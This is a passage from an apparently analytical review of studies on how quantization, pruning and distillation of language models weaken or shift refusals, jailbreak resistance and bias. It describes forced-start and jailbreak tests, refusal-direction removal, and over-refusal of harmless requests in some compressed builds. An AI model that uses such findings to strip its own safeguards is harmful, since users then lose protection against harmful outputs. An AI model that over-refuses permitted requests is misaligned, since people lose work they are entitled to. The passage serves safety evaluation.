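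If we require quality to stay within 2 points of the baseline in either direction, four of the nine cases drop out, including the three with the largest losses. The remaining five are both builds of Llama-3.2-3B, both builds of Mistral-7B and the Q3_K_S build of Llama-3.2-1B. They lose 12 to 23 points, which is far less than 68 but still serious for anyone who relies on the refusals.

Kadadekar's results also depend on how refusals are counted. Phrase matching shows a drop whenever a build stops using stock refusal phrases, even if it still refuses in other words. For Mistral-7B at Q4_K_M, the phrase count and the judge's count differ by 65 points. By the judge's count, no Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.18 points, so the Llama-3.2-1B build at that setting is a hidden-danger case only by phrase matching.

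The judge's labels did show large changes elsewhere, of up to 56.82 points among the AWQ builds and 51.36 among the GPTQ builds. Those maximums may belong to the Qwen2.5-1.5B builds that failed in every respect, so they don't confirm the individual hidden cases. Kadadekar also had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 replies. Its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them, and none of the ten cases changed category. This makes it unlikely that the result came from one judge's unusual labeling, although two language models can make the same errors and no human checked the labels.

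Differences in software could also explain the results. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds through Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp, and used separate libraries for AWQ and GPTQ. These programs can differ in the text they add around a user's request, and refusal rates are sensitive to that text. The cases may be concentrated in AWQ and GPTQ because those methods harm refusal more, but a difference in prompt handling could produce a similar pattern. It could also help explain why BERTScore jumped by almost the same amount in two builds made by different methods.

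Kadadekar describes only one case as close to the 10-point cutoff, but four of the ten cases lost less than 14 points. The two Llama-3.2-3B builds are the best evidence in the study because their quality scores hardly moved, yet they lost 50 and 46 refusals on a test of 220 prompts.

### Seven compression techniques compared

von Rad and colleagues cover more ground with UNICOMP, which applies seven compression techniques and more than 40 datasets to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They express each result as a percentage of the original model's score, so that 100 means nothing was lost. Across 17 combinations of technique and model, builds that kept more of their general performance also tended to keep more truthfulness, robustness and ethical judgement, with rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.90. For safety the correlation was −0.04, or practically none.

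The safety score averages resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of plainly harmful requests (which von Rad and colleagues call misuse), and a test of over-refusal. The next table gives the jailbreak and misuse results for Llama-3.1-8B, along with the share of knowledge retained and the combined safety score. "2:4" means pruning that zeroes two weights in every group of four, a pattern that lets some chips run the model faster. The Minitron models are 4-billion-weight students that NVIDIA made from Llama-3.1-8B by pruning and then distillation. NVIDIA removed whole layers to make one ("depth") and narrowed the layers to make the other ("width").

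| Build of Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge retained (%) | Jailbreak resistance | Misuse refusal | Combined safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 87.0 | 87.0 | 100 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 99.8 | 77.9 | 87.1 | 98.0 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 99.9 | 37.0 | 88.7 | 84.4 |
| Wanda, 50% | 83.7 | 91.0 | 77.9 | 100.7 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 61.1 | 91.0 | 59.5 | 95.7 |
| Minitron, depth | 92.3 | 87.9 | 36.0 | 86.4 |
| Minitron, width | 95.1 | 87.9 | 35.6 | 84.2 |

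Quantizing Llama with GPTQ preserves nearly all of the model's knowledge but lowers its resistance to jailbreaks by 50 points, a loss that a knowledge test alone could miss. All of Llama's safety loss comes from the jailbreak test, and the quantized model refuses plain harmful requests slightly more often than the original. On Qwen2.5-7B, GPTQ preserves 99.1% of knowledge while the safety score drops to 86.8.

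The scoring is also least reliable on the jailbreak test. Von Rad and colleagues' automatic classifier agreed with human labels on only 8 of 13 jailbreak replies, because many jailbreaks ask for answers in odd formats, such as text with digits in place of letters. They therefore advise caution about the absolute jailbreak rates, but argue that comparisons between models are less affected because the same classifier scores them all. That argument would not hold if one model answered in odd formats more often than another.

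Some of the jailbreak figures are also suspiciously alike. The original Llama and the original Qwen both score 86.97, and three very different builds of Qwen all score exactly 35.00. Such coincidences are improbable on a test with 1,300 prompts, so I would not rely much on any single jailbreak figure until someone repeats the measurement. Noise of this kind would also push the measured correlation between performance and safety towards zero, whatever the true relationship is.

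The students' loss is easier to believe. Both Minitron models refuse only about 36% of plain harmful requests, against 87% for the original, and on this kind of request the classifier matched the human labels in all 13 replies checked. They still retain more than 92% of the original's knowledge, so a developer who ran only knowledge tests would miss the loss. A developer who tested more broadly would see a problem, because the students keep less than half of the original's ability to follow detailed instructions. Low-Rank Clone, a student made from Qwen2.5-7B, has the lowest safety score, at 71.9, and retains 91.9% of the original's knowledge. Much of its drop in safety again comes from the jailbreak test, where it is one of the three builds that scored 35.00. Its refusal of plain harmful requests fell less, from 91.0% to 81.2%.

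von Rad and colleagues conclude that Llama's safety is notably robust, since no build scores below 84. The separate results are less comforting. Under 2:4 pruning with Wanda, refusal of harmful requests fell by 27 points, but small gains on the other two tests brought the combined score back up to 95.7. An average over several safety tests can hide a lost safeguard in much the same way as a quality score can.

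### New stereotypes at low precision

Rounding might damage other trained behaviours besides refusal. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) studied the habit of withholding judgement when a question invites a stereotype. They used 12,148 questions from BBQ, a standard test of social bias. The text of these questions never gives enough information to say which of two people fits a description, so the right answer is always "unknown". Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini answered every question five times at each of five levels of precision.

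Rath and Maliakkal then took the questions to which the full-precision model had never given the stereotyped answer and counted how many received at least one such answer after quantization.

| Precision | Questions with new stereotyped answers | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.1–0.9% | under 0.1% |
| 4-bit | 2.2–5.6% | 2.8–10.5% |
| 3-bit | 6.0–21.1% | 10.2–83.3% |

This count can only find changes for the worse because it starts from questions with a perfect record. Some answers would also vary between runs even without quantization. The 8-bit row roughly shows how much of the effect is chance, since those builds are almost identical to the originals, and the 4-bit and 3-bit figures are well above the 8-bit ones. The overall averages also worsened. Between full precision and 3 bits, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%, and the share of "unknown" answers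 fell from 76.4% to 63.1%.

The damage at 3 bits is real, then, but it is hardly unnoticed. Perplexity rose by 27.5% for Qwen and 83.3% for Phi, which any routine check would flag. Mistral is the more worrying case, with 17.7% of questions affected and a rise of only 10.2%. At 4 bits the changes are harder to spot and also much smaller. (The paper's abstract puts the 4-bit rise in perplexity at under 3% for all three models, but its own measurements show that only Mistral stayed below that.)

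### Small models on devices

In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 100 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to six chat models of the kind that run on phones and laptops, with 1 to 8 billion weights. They tested each model in its original form, at 8 bits, at 4 bits, and with 10% or 20% of its weights pruned by magnitude. Their main measure, "safety erosion", is the share of requests that the original refused and the compressed version answered. At 4 bits, it ranged from 2% for Llama-3.1-8B to 10% for Phi-3.5-mini. The highest figure was 14%, for Llama-3.2-1B with 20% of its weights pruned, which is light by the standards of pruning research.

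Li and colleagues take this as confirmation that compression systematically degrades guardrails, but at 4 bits, five of the six models, all but Gemma-2-2B, gained at least as many refusals as they lost. Subtracting the lost refusals from the total number of changed outcomes, which they also report, gives the number gained. The 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-1B changed its response to 21 requests, losing 5 refusals and gaining 16, so it refused more than the original did. The pruning results give the claim more support. At 20% sparsity, Qwen2.5-7B lost 7 refusals and gained 2.

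The refusal detector could err in either direction. It looks for a few words and phrases, including "illegal", "dangerous" and "harmful", so it would count a reply that explained how to do something and then called it dangerous as a refusal. The lost refusals still matter to the modest claim, because a build with an unchanged refusal rate may answer several requests that the original declined. Neither a quality score nor the overall refusal rate would show which ones.

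All the safety measurements from Kharinaev and colleagues onwards, apart from those in *Q-resafe*, come from models with at most about 8 billion weights. These are a fair sample of the models that run on phones and laptops, but they provide little evidence about larger models on servers. Von Rad and colleagues compressed models of up to 70 billion weights and found that larger ones generally kept more of their abilities, but they tested only text prediction and mathematics at that scale. Among the models Li and colleagues tested, size poorly predicted how many responses would change. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B changed its response to 6 requests and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B to 21, but Gemma-2-2B changed its response to only 5 and the larger Mistral-7B to 18.

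## The case that the effect has no fixed direction

A compressed model can lose some refusals and gain others. When Li and colleagues quantized six small chat models to 4 bits, five of them gained at least as many refusals as they lost. People who think the effect has no fixed direction regard this as normal. Rounding slightly changes billions of weights in a pattern unrelated to refusal, and many other patterns of the same size were possible. The quantized model may therefore refuse more often than the original, less often, or about as often, and nobody can tell which without testing it.

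### Decisions near a tie

At the start of a reply, a chat model in effect chooses between refusing and complying. The firmness of such a choice is its margin $m$, the log-probability of the option the model prefers minus that of the best alternative. A margin of 1 means the preferred option is about 2.7 times as likely. If compression changes the margin by $\Delta m$, the choice flips when

$$m + \Delta m < 0 .$$

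A small change can therefore flip only narrow choices, and only if it lowers the margin.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined 802 compressed or artificially perturbed copies of 19 models. The methods included round-to-nearest, GPTQ, AWQ, Wanda and random noise. Where the two leading tokens were close, the typical copy lowered the margin between them 50.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The study tested next-token choices on mathematics problems, exam questions and encyclopedia text, so the result shows how compression affects narrow choices in general but is not direct evidence about refusals.

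Quantization can change a model's choices in opposite directions, leaving its accuracy almost the same. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested reward models, which developers use to score replies when training chat models. One 4-bit copy differed from the original model in 3.99% of its choices between two replies, but its accuracy differed by only 0.03 points because nearly as many choices went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

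Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, propose a more systematic effect. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which summarises their work, they find that quantization shrinks margins roughly along a straight line,

$$m' \approx c\,m + b,$$

with $c$ usually below one, and that the fitted line predicts how many decisions flip in 16 language models. Shrinkage alone can't flip anything, since a positive margin multiplied by a positive $c$ stays positive. Flips need a negative $b$ or some scatter around the line. With $c = 0.8$ and $b = -0.3$, a margin of 0.2 becomes −0.14 and the choice flips, while a margin of 3 becomes 2.1 and survives.

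Shrinking the margin between refusing and complying weakens whichever option the model originally preferred, so the net change depends on whether narrow refusals or narrow compliances are more common. Suppose a model narrowly refuses 30 requests and narrowly complies with 10, and a third of these choices flip. It loses 10 refusals and gains about 3. A well-trained model refuses nearly all harmful requests made without a jailbreak, so most flips on those requests will be lost refusals. On jailbreaks that succeed about half the time, refusals could rise or fall.

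The straight line may not hold in every case. *Sirius-Tiamat* fitted it to a small model that picks from a fixed list of options, and found that rounding left the slope close to one and lowered all the margins by a similar amount, with more scatter at fewer bits. But in both accounts, choices flip mainly when margins are small. Rounding this model to 4 bits changed 4.3% of its choices on material resembling its training data, where 4% of margins were below 1, and 21.4% on public benchmark questions, where 59% of margins were below 1.

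*QuantiBias* (2026) uses the same idea to explain why its models kept refusing overtly harmful requests at low precision while their open-ended answers became more biased. If rounding acts like random noise of typical size $\sigma$, and every margin for some behaviour is at least $m_{\min}$, the share of choices that flip is at most

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m_{\min}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the smallest margin is three times the noise, at most 0.1% of choices flip. If it only equals the noise, the limit is 16%. Removing a bit roughly doubles the rounding step, and if the noise doubles with it, these limits rise to about 7% and 31%. Refusals of plain requests could then survive compression that changes many borderline ones.

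### What happened to three chat models

Kaya looked for such changes in refusal itself, in 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main copies were made with round-to-nearest quantization, the default in mlx-lm, a program for running language models on Apple computers.

Kaya used two kinds of test. In the "forced start", Kaya gave the model 562 harmful requests, each followed by the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and let it continue. Those tokens came from a copy of the same model with its refusal direction removed. In the "free start", the model received 400 jailbreak prompts and began the reply itself.

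With a forced start, the original Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 18.0% of requests and the 4-bit copy on 24.2%, a rise of 6.2 percentage points according to a language-model judge. Kaya's own labels put the rise at 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Many replies reached the 128-token limit just as they began to comply, and the judge tended not to count those as harmful. The size of the rise is uncertain, but it appears in both sets of labels.

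Quantizing Llama-3.2-3B to 4 bits had the opposite effect, but only when the model generated the whole reply. Its compliance with jailbreaks then fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. Only the original complied with 54 of the prompts, and only the 4-bit copy complied with 13 others. The difference disappeared when Kaya began the replies to the same prompts with "Sure, here is", so on these prompts it depended on the model generating its own first words.

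Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either test. On 200 prompts that Kaya used for development, quantization raised its compliance by 10.0 points, but this small sample was misleading. On the 400 new prompts, the rise was only 3.8 points and was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, compliance also rose by 3.8 points, with an interval from 1.8 to 6.0. Quantization may therefore have made this model slightly more compliant, though the main tests did not establish this.

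### Why fewer successful jailbreaks did not make Llama safer

The 4-bit copy of Llama became more likely to refuse requests written in the style of jailbreaks, whether or not they were harmful. This improved its results on real jailbreaks, but it also refused more harmless requests. Of the 210 harmless jailbreak-style requests that Kaya tested, the original refused 9.5% and the copy refused 15.2%. The copy refused 17 that the original had answered and answered 5 that the original had refused. Its refusal rate on ordinary safe requests from XSTest hardly changed.

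Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on the same harmless requests fell instead, from 21.0% to 12.4%. Kaya hadn't planned either comparison in advance, so both need repeating, but they suggest that rounding can change how a model reacts to a style of writing without changing how well it recognises harm.

General deterioration doesn't explain these results either. Kaya measured how well each copy predicted the original's replies to harmless prompts. Perplexity rose by about 4% for 4-bit Llama, which had the largest shift on jailbreaks, and by about 15% for the two Qwen models. Another 4-bit format, MXFP4, raised Qwen2.5-3B's perplexity by about 30% but left its forced-start behaviour almost unchanged.

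### Separating the size of an error from its pattern

There are two plausible reasons why Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B moved in opposite directions. Each model might move the same way under any weight disturbance of the same size, or its direction might depend on the particular rounding error. Kaya compared these explanations by disturbing the weights as much as rounding does, but in different patterns.

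For each weight matrix $W$, the rounding error is

$$E = \widehat{W} - W,$$

where $\widehat{W}$ is the matrix that the program restores from the 4-bit codes. If rounding turns a weight of 0.0337 into 0.03, the error for that weight is −0.0037. Kaya calculated this error throughout the model and built 16-bit copies with altered versions of it. The mirror version subtracts $E$ instead of adding it. The shuffled versions move the errors around within each group of 64 weights. The Gaussian versions replace them with random noise of the same overall size in each row. Two more versions add half or twice the real error.

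The shifts below are changes in harmful compliance, in percentage points, with a forced start for Qwen2.5-3B and a free start for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Version | What happens to a weight of 0.0337 | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | becomes 0.0300 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror | becomes 0.0374 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the error | becomes 0.03185 | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | becomes 0.0263 | +10.7 | −17.8 |
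| Shuffled, three builds | gets an error from its group | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three builds | gets random noise | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

Before running the full comparisons, Kaya checked the construction by adding the real error, unaltered, to a 16-bit model. This reproduced both shifts, at +4.8 and −10.7 points, so the changed weights must be responsible rather than the software that runs 4-bit files.

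The builds with shuffled and Gaussian errors averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, neither distinguishable from zero. This counts against the idea that the size of the error alone determines the direction of the effect. These errors were as large as the real rounding error, so if only size mattered, they should have shifted each model's result in the same direction as rounding did.

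Subtracting the error changed the sign of both estimates. Neither mirror result is significantly different from zero by itself, but each differs clearly from the real build's. If $s(E)$ is the shift from adding the error and $s(-E)$ the shift from subtracting it, the part that reverses with the sign is

$$\frac{s(E) - s(-E)}{2},$$

which comes to +4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.0 for Llama-3.2-3B. Harm that came equally from moving the weights either way would cancel out of this figure. For Llama, a further −3.3 points doesn't reverse, so as much as a third of its shift may be a response to disturbance as such.

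The effect grows steadily across the half and double doses, with no obvious threshold. Half the real error made Llama 5.8 points less compliant while raising perplexity by only about 0.5%, which an ordinary quality check would probably miss. No quantizer produces such a build, but the result shows that a very small change in a model's predictions can come with a change in its refusals.

Kaya concludes that both shifts are specific to the rounding error. The evidence is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama. Llama's three shuffled builds averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, while its Gaussian builds averaged +2.5. Shuffling keeps the same set of errors within each group of weights, and Gaussian noise doesn't, so part of the effect may depend on how error is spread across groups rather than on which weight gets which error. Three builds of each kind are too few to settle this.

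Rounding has a specific effect on refusal, but perhaps so does every disturbance of this size, often of a few points. One shuffled error made Llama 7.3 points less compliant and one Gaussian error made it 6.5 points more compliant, and both changes were statistically significant. Rounding moved each model further than any of the six random errors did, but six samples give only a rough idea of how unusual that is.

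### The same bit width, different behaviour

Different ways of making a 4-bit copy had different effects, as expected if the pattern of the error matters. Llama's compliance with jailbreaks fell by 10.3 points with the default rounding, 16.0 with MXFP4 and 5.2 with GPTQ. It rose slightly with AWQ and llama.cpp's Q4_K_M, though neither rise was distinguishable from zero. AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start shift, at +4.8 points, but Q4_K_M didn't. The extra fraction of a bit in Q4_K_M doesn't explain this, because a different build with the same 5 bits per weight shifted Qwen2.5-3B by +4.1 points.

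Kaya's results differ even more from Kadadekar's. Refusal rates fell by 23 and 21 points in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B, whereas Kaya's AWQ copy of the same model showed no clear shift and the GPTQ copy became harder to jailbreak. The two studies used different prompts and software and counted refusals differently, so both may be right about the copies they tested. But neither result would help much in predicting the other, even for the same model and quantization method.

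### Compression that raises jailbreak resistance

*Compressed but Compromised?*, presented at a 2025 workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, found that mild compression made models harder to jailbreak. Pruning 10–30% of the weights or quantizing to as few as 4 bits increased resistance, while heavier compression reduced it. This is strong evidence against the idea that any loss of precision weakens safeguards. But it implies that the amount of compression predicts the result, which isn't quite the same as the effect having no fixed direction. Kaya's three models don't follow that pattern closely, since only Llama became clearly more resistant at 4 bits.

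A pruned model may also resist a jailbreak only because it has become worse at following instructions. Jailbreaks often rely on elaborate instructions, such as playing a role or answering in an odd format. Von Rad and colleagues' results with Wanda fit this explanation, since the half-pruned Llama-3.1-8B resisted slightly more jailbreaks but refused fewer plain harmful requests, whereas a stronger safeguard should have improved both scores.

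### Sampling temperature and the average model

Kaya always had the model output its most likely next token, which is equivalent to setting the temperature to zero. In ordinary use, programs often set a higher temperature, which adds randomness by making the model output less likely tokens more often.

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) compared 16-bit originals of nine chat models with 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ copies at six temperatures from 0 to 1. Six language models judged about 322,000 replies. Quantizing to 4 bits lowered the attack success rate or left it unchanged in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model before quantization, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

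Temperature destabilised decisions more than quantization did. In vulnerable models, Prasad and Pal's measure of instability reached 53.0% at temperature 1, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. Raising the temperature of a quantized model mostly did no more damage than the two effects added together, and often less. This makes sense if both mainly affect close decisions, because rounding can do little more to destabilise a decision that randomness already makes unstable. In Kaya's sampled runs, which fit this explanation, two runs of the original Llama disagreed on 18.9% of forced-start prompts, and a run of the original disagreed with a run of the 4-bit copy on 19.4%.

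The seven-out-of-nine result is reassuring about quantization in general, but results for very small models are less so. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) gave 520 plain harmful instructions to eight chat models with fewer than 2 billion weights. At 4 bits, failures to refuse rose significantly in four of the models and fell significantly in none. After using human labels to correct for errors in their refusal detector, they estimate that harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points on average. This is the best evidence against a purely neutral effect, although the average increase is small.

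Three of the four models that got worse belong to the SmolLM2 series, whose successor was the exception in Prasad and Pal's experiment. The direction may be fairly consistent within some model families, particularly those with weaker safety training. But even there, the number of bits doesn't reliably predict the direction. SmolLM2-1.7B's rate of failing to refuse was 18.5 points higher than the original's at 4 bits and 10.2 points lower at 8 bits.

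### What the second view concedes

An individual 4-bit copy can still be unsafe when the average change is near zero, because that average can include one model that refuses much more and another that refuses much less. SmolLM3-3B's attack success rate nearly doubled, for example, and several of Kadadekar's builds lost even more refusals. Kaya acknowledges this risk and recommends 8-bit copies where memory allows, because none of them shifted significantly after correction. For 4-bit copies, Kaya advises comparing each one with its original, because none of bits per weight, perplexity or movement along the refusal direction reliably predicted which builds would change.

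The same uncertainty applies to KV cache quantization, which rounds the temporary record a model keeps of earlier tokens rather than its weights. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They found that the precision at which refusal collapsed differed by up to four bits between model families, and that no bit width was safe for all of them. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

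## The case for selecting with safety in view

People who hold the third view blame lost refusals on how compression methods choose what to keep. The usual methods treat a change that turns a refusal into compliance as no worse than any other change of the same size. A method that took the difference into account might preserve refusals while giving up little else, particularly if refusals depend on a small share of the weights, as Wei and colleagues argue.

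Some researchers choose different weights to keep or protect, some change the loss that guides the quantizer, and some compress the model in the usual way and then repair it.

### Protecting different weights

Critical Weight Protection keeps the weights that matter most to safety at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, measure how much a weight matters by squaring the slope of the loss and averaging over a set of examples:

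$$I(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial w}\right)^2, \qquad \text{SafeScore}(w) = I_{\text{safe}}(w) - \beta\, I_{\text{gen}}(w).$$

The method uses 128 examples from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, for $I_{\text{safe}}$ and 128 ordinary instructions with answers for $I_{\text{gen}}$. It calculates a similar score for fairness, using pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, and adds the two together.

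With $\beta = 1$, a weight with a safety sensitivity of 5 and a general sensitivity of 1 scores 4. A weight with sensitivities of 9 and 8 scores 1, although it matters more to safety. In pruning this would do little harm, because an ordinary rule would keep the second weight anyway. Quantization rounds every unprotected weight, so the subtraction can give weights that matter to both safety and general performance less protection than weights that matter mainly to safety. Changing $\beta$ to 0.5 or 1.5 changed the results little.

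The comparison with plain 4-bit AWQ is unequal, because by default the method keeps 60% of the weights at 16 bits. The average is then

$$0.6 \times 16 + 0.4 \times 4 = 11.2 \text{ bits per weight}.$$

The protected build of a model with seven billion weights would take 9.8 gigabytes, compared with 3.5 at 4 bits and 7 at 8 bits. Anyone with room for it could run an 8-bit copy instead, and Kaya found no significant shift in refusals at 8 bits. Most of the 8-bit builds that Al Hakim and colleagues tested also stayed close to their originals.

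Their results for Llama-3.1-8B are strange in another way. Do-Not-Answer and HEx-PHI are sets of harmful requests in English, and MultiJail has the same harmful requests in several languages.

| Test | Original | AWQ, 4-bit | Critical weights protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Not-Answer, harmful replies (%) | 6.1 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| HEx-PHI, harmful replies (%) | 9.7 | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| MultiJail in English, safe replies (%) | 83.3 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
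| MultiJail in Korean, safe replies (%) | 15.2 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| MultiJail in Arabic, safe replies (%) | 31.9 | 24.7 | 89.1 |

Plain AWQ stays closer to the original model than the protected build does on all five tests. The protected build keeps 60% of its weights unrounded and should therefore behave more like the original, so preserving weights can't be the whole explanation for its better scores.

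The Korean result shows the problem most clearly. Of the original model's replies in Korean, 26.3% were unsafe and 58.1% were invalid (irrelevant or not in natural sentences). Even if the protected build had replaced every unsafe reply with a safe one, only 41.6% of its replies would have been safe. The rest of the rise to 66.1% must come from fewer invalid replies. There is no obvious reason partial rounding would make a model more coherent in Korean, and the two models may have differed in some other way, such as how the researchers ran them. AWQ's apparent loss of safety in Korean is also misleading, since its unsafe replies fell from 26.3% to 22.4% while its invalid ones rose.

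The Gemma-7B results are more believable evidence. AWQ raised the model's rate of harmful replies on Do-Not-Answer from 5.4% to 8.0%, and protecting the critical weights lowered it to 6.6%, reversing just over half of the increase.

Al Hakim and colleagues also compared their score with SNIP while protecting the same share of weights. With 20% protected, Llama gave 20 harmful replies to the 300 HEx-PHI requests under their score and 28 under SNIP. On Do-Not-Answer, SNIP did better, with 3.4% against 4.8%. Neither score is clearly the better guide to safety, and the experiment doesn't show whether either beats a label-free score that protects the same share of weights. Their closest test of that question measured fairness. They reversed their score to protect weights that mattered to general text but not to fairness. The resulting model scored lower on fairness than plain AWQ, despite having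 60% of its weights unrounded.

### Pruning that responds to harmful prompts

Ordinary pruning removes the same weights for every input, while probe pruning chooses which channels to skip for each input as the model runs. It sends a small part of the input a few layers ahead, measures how strongly each channel responds, and skips the least important ones. This saves computation but not storage, since the skipped channels may be needed for the next input.

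Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, added a safety check and called the result Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning. They first recorded each channel's activity on general web text and on harmless and harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes. When new prompts arrive, the program turns their channel activity into a distribution $p$ that sums to one and compares it with the recorded distributions. It protects extra channels when

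$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_{\text{harmless}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_{\text{harmful}}) \ge \tau,$$

that is, when the new activity looks more like the harmful prompts by at least a margin $\tau$. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which contradicts its own description of the check.)

Suppose a layer has 1,000 channels and the program must skip 30% of them. Ordinary probe pruning keeps the 700 with the highest importance scores. When the check detects harmful prompts, the new version first keeps the 300 channels that were most active on harmful prompts, then adds the 400 remaining channels with the highest importance scores. Both versions keep 700 channels, so they are compared at equal compression.

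At 30% pruning, the safety check raised the refusal rate on WildJailbreak from 0.38 to 0.57, while random pruning gave 0.32. Patel and colleagues report these figures for Llama-2-7B, but they also report a second, smaller improvement for the same model, so one of the two is presumably for Qwen2.5-14B. The improvement on Gemma-3-12B was 13%.

A higher refusal rate is only an improvement if the extra refusals are of harmful requests. Patel and colleagues therefore treated the unpruned model's decisions as correct and measured how often the pruned models agreed with them. For Llama-2-7B at 30% pruning, agreement was 74.1% with the safety check and 62.4% without it. (These figures are from their table; their text gives slightly different ones.) This suggests that the check did more than make the model refuse indiscriminately, although they don't report refusals of harmless prompts separately.

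Their toxicity results are weaker evidence. Under ordinary probe pruning, Llama-2-7B's average toxicity score peaked at 0.044 with 20% of channels pruned. With the safety check, it stayed near 0.0075, about the same as the unpruned model's. But toxicity scores mostly measure abusive language, and polite instructions for committing fraud could score very low. Toxicity also fell again under heavier pruning, which Patel and colleagues say may only reflect flatter, less coherent text. Degraded text alone probably doesn't explain the gap at 20%, since both versions had lost the same number of channels, but a measure of text quality at each pruning level would have helped rule that out.

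The check may also be less reliable outside the experiment. Patel and colleagues tested it on new prompts from the same collection they had used to set it up, so an unfamiliar style of jailbreak might not trigger it. They also combined the activity across each batch of 20 prompts, which could hide one harmful request among 19 ordinary ones.

The same approach could in principle protect truthfulness, by calculating importance scores on true and false answers instead of refusals. Pruning may not need such a rule, though, because von Rad and colleagues found that pruned models that kept more of their general performance also tended to keep more of their truthfulness.

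### Changing what the quantizer aims for

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, left the number of bits alone and changed the loss. (PTQ stands for post-training quantization, the usual kind.) They rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, which does more damage than rounding weights alone. To limit it, they multiplied the weights by a matrix $T$ before rounding and the inputs by its inverse:

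$$WX = (WT)(T^{-1}X).$$

Without rounding, this changes nothing. With rounding, some choices of $T$ give much smaller errors than others. A label-free method called OSTQuant learns $T$ by making the quantized model's predictions match the original's. Wee and colleagues added a second term that pushes the predictions away from those of the base model, the version of the model before chat training:

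$$L = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{chat}} \,\|\, p_{\text{quant}}) - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_{\text{quant}}).$$

The first term covers the 500 tokens with the highest probability under the chat model, and the second covers the 500 on which the chat and base models differ most. The method requires only 128 passages from Wikipedia and a copy of the base model, with no harmful requests or refusals. It uses the difference between the two models to estimate what chat training added, but that difference also includes much besides safety, such as how to follow instructions and format answers.

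Both builds are the same size. Quantizing Llama-2-7B on one A100 GPU took 26 minutes with the new loss and about 22 without it. On SafetyBench, the multiple-choice test, the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6, the OSTQuant build 57.5 and the new build 60.1. The new build's gains over OSTQuant were smaller on Llama-2-7B (from 48.9 to 49.7) and Qwen2-7B (from 66.5 to 66.8).

This is one of the fairest comparisons of size and cost, but SafetyBench is a poor test of refusal. Kharinaev and colleagues removed Llama-3.1-8B's refusal direction without changing its SafetyBench score. Wee and colleagues also tested Qwen2-7B on AdvBench, where their build had the lowest attack success rate of those they compared. Their SafetyBench gain on Llama-3.1-8B may be inflated because the headline result uses the best-scoring $\alpha$. The scores were 58.1 at an $\alpha$ of 0.5, 60.1 at 0.75 and 59.0 at 1.0.

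The second term can also push the model too far. Suppose the base model begins a reply with "Sure" with probability 0.6 and the chat model with probability 0.2, and call the quantized model's probability $q$. With $\alpha = 0.75$, and ignoring the restriction to selected tokens, the part of the loss that involves $q$ is

$$-0.2 \log q + 0.75 \times 0.6 \log q = 0.25 \log q,$$

which keeps falling as $q$ approaches zero. The loss therefore rewards making "Sure" much less likely than it was in the chat model. Wee and colleagues argue in an appendix that the full version of their loss, with $\alpha = 1$, is lowest when the quantized model matches the chat model exactly, but the same calculation shows that it isn't. Their experiments bear this out. With $\alpha = 1$ and no restriction to selected tokens, perplexity rose to about 69,000. The restriction kept it at 8.43, close to the 8.29 that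 OSTQuant gave. A milder overshoot could still appear as over-refusal, which neither SafetyBench nor AdvBench would detect.

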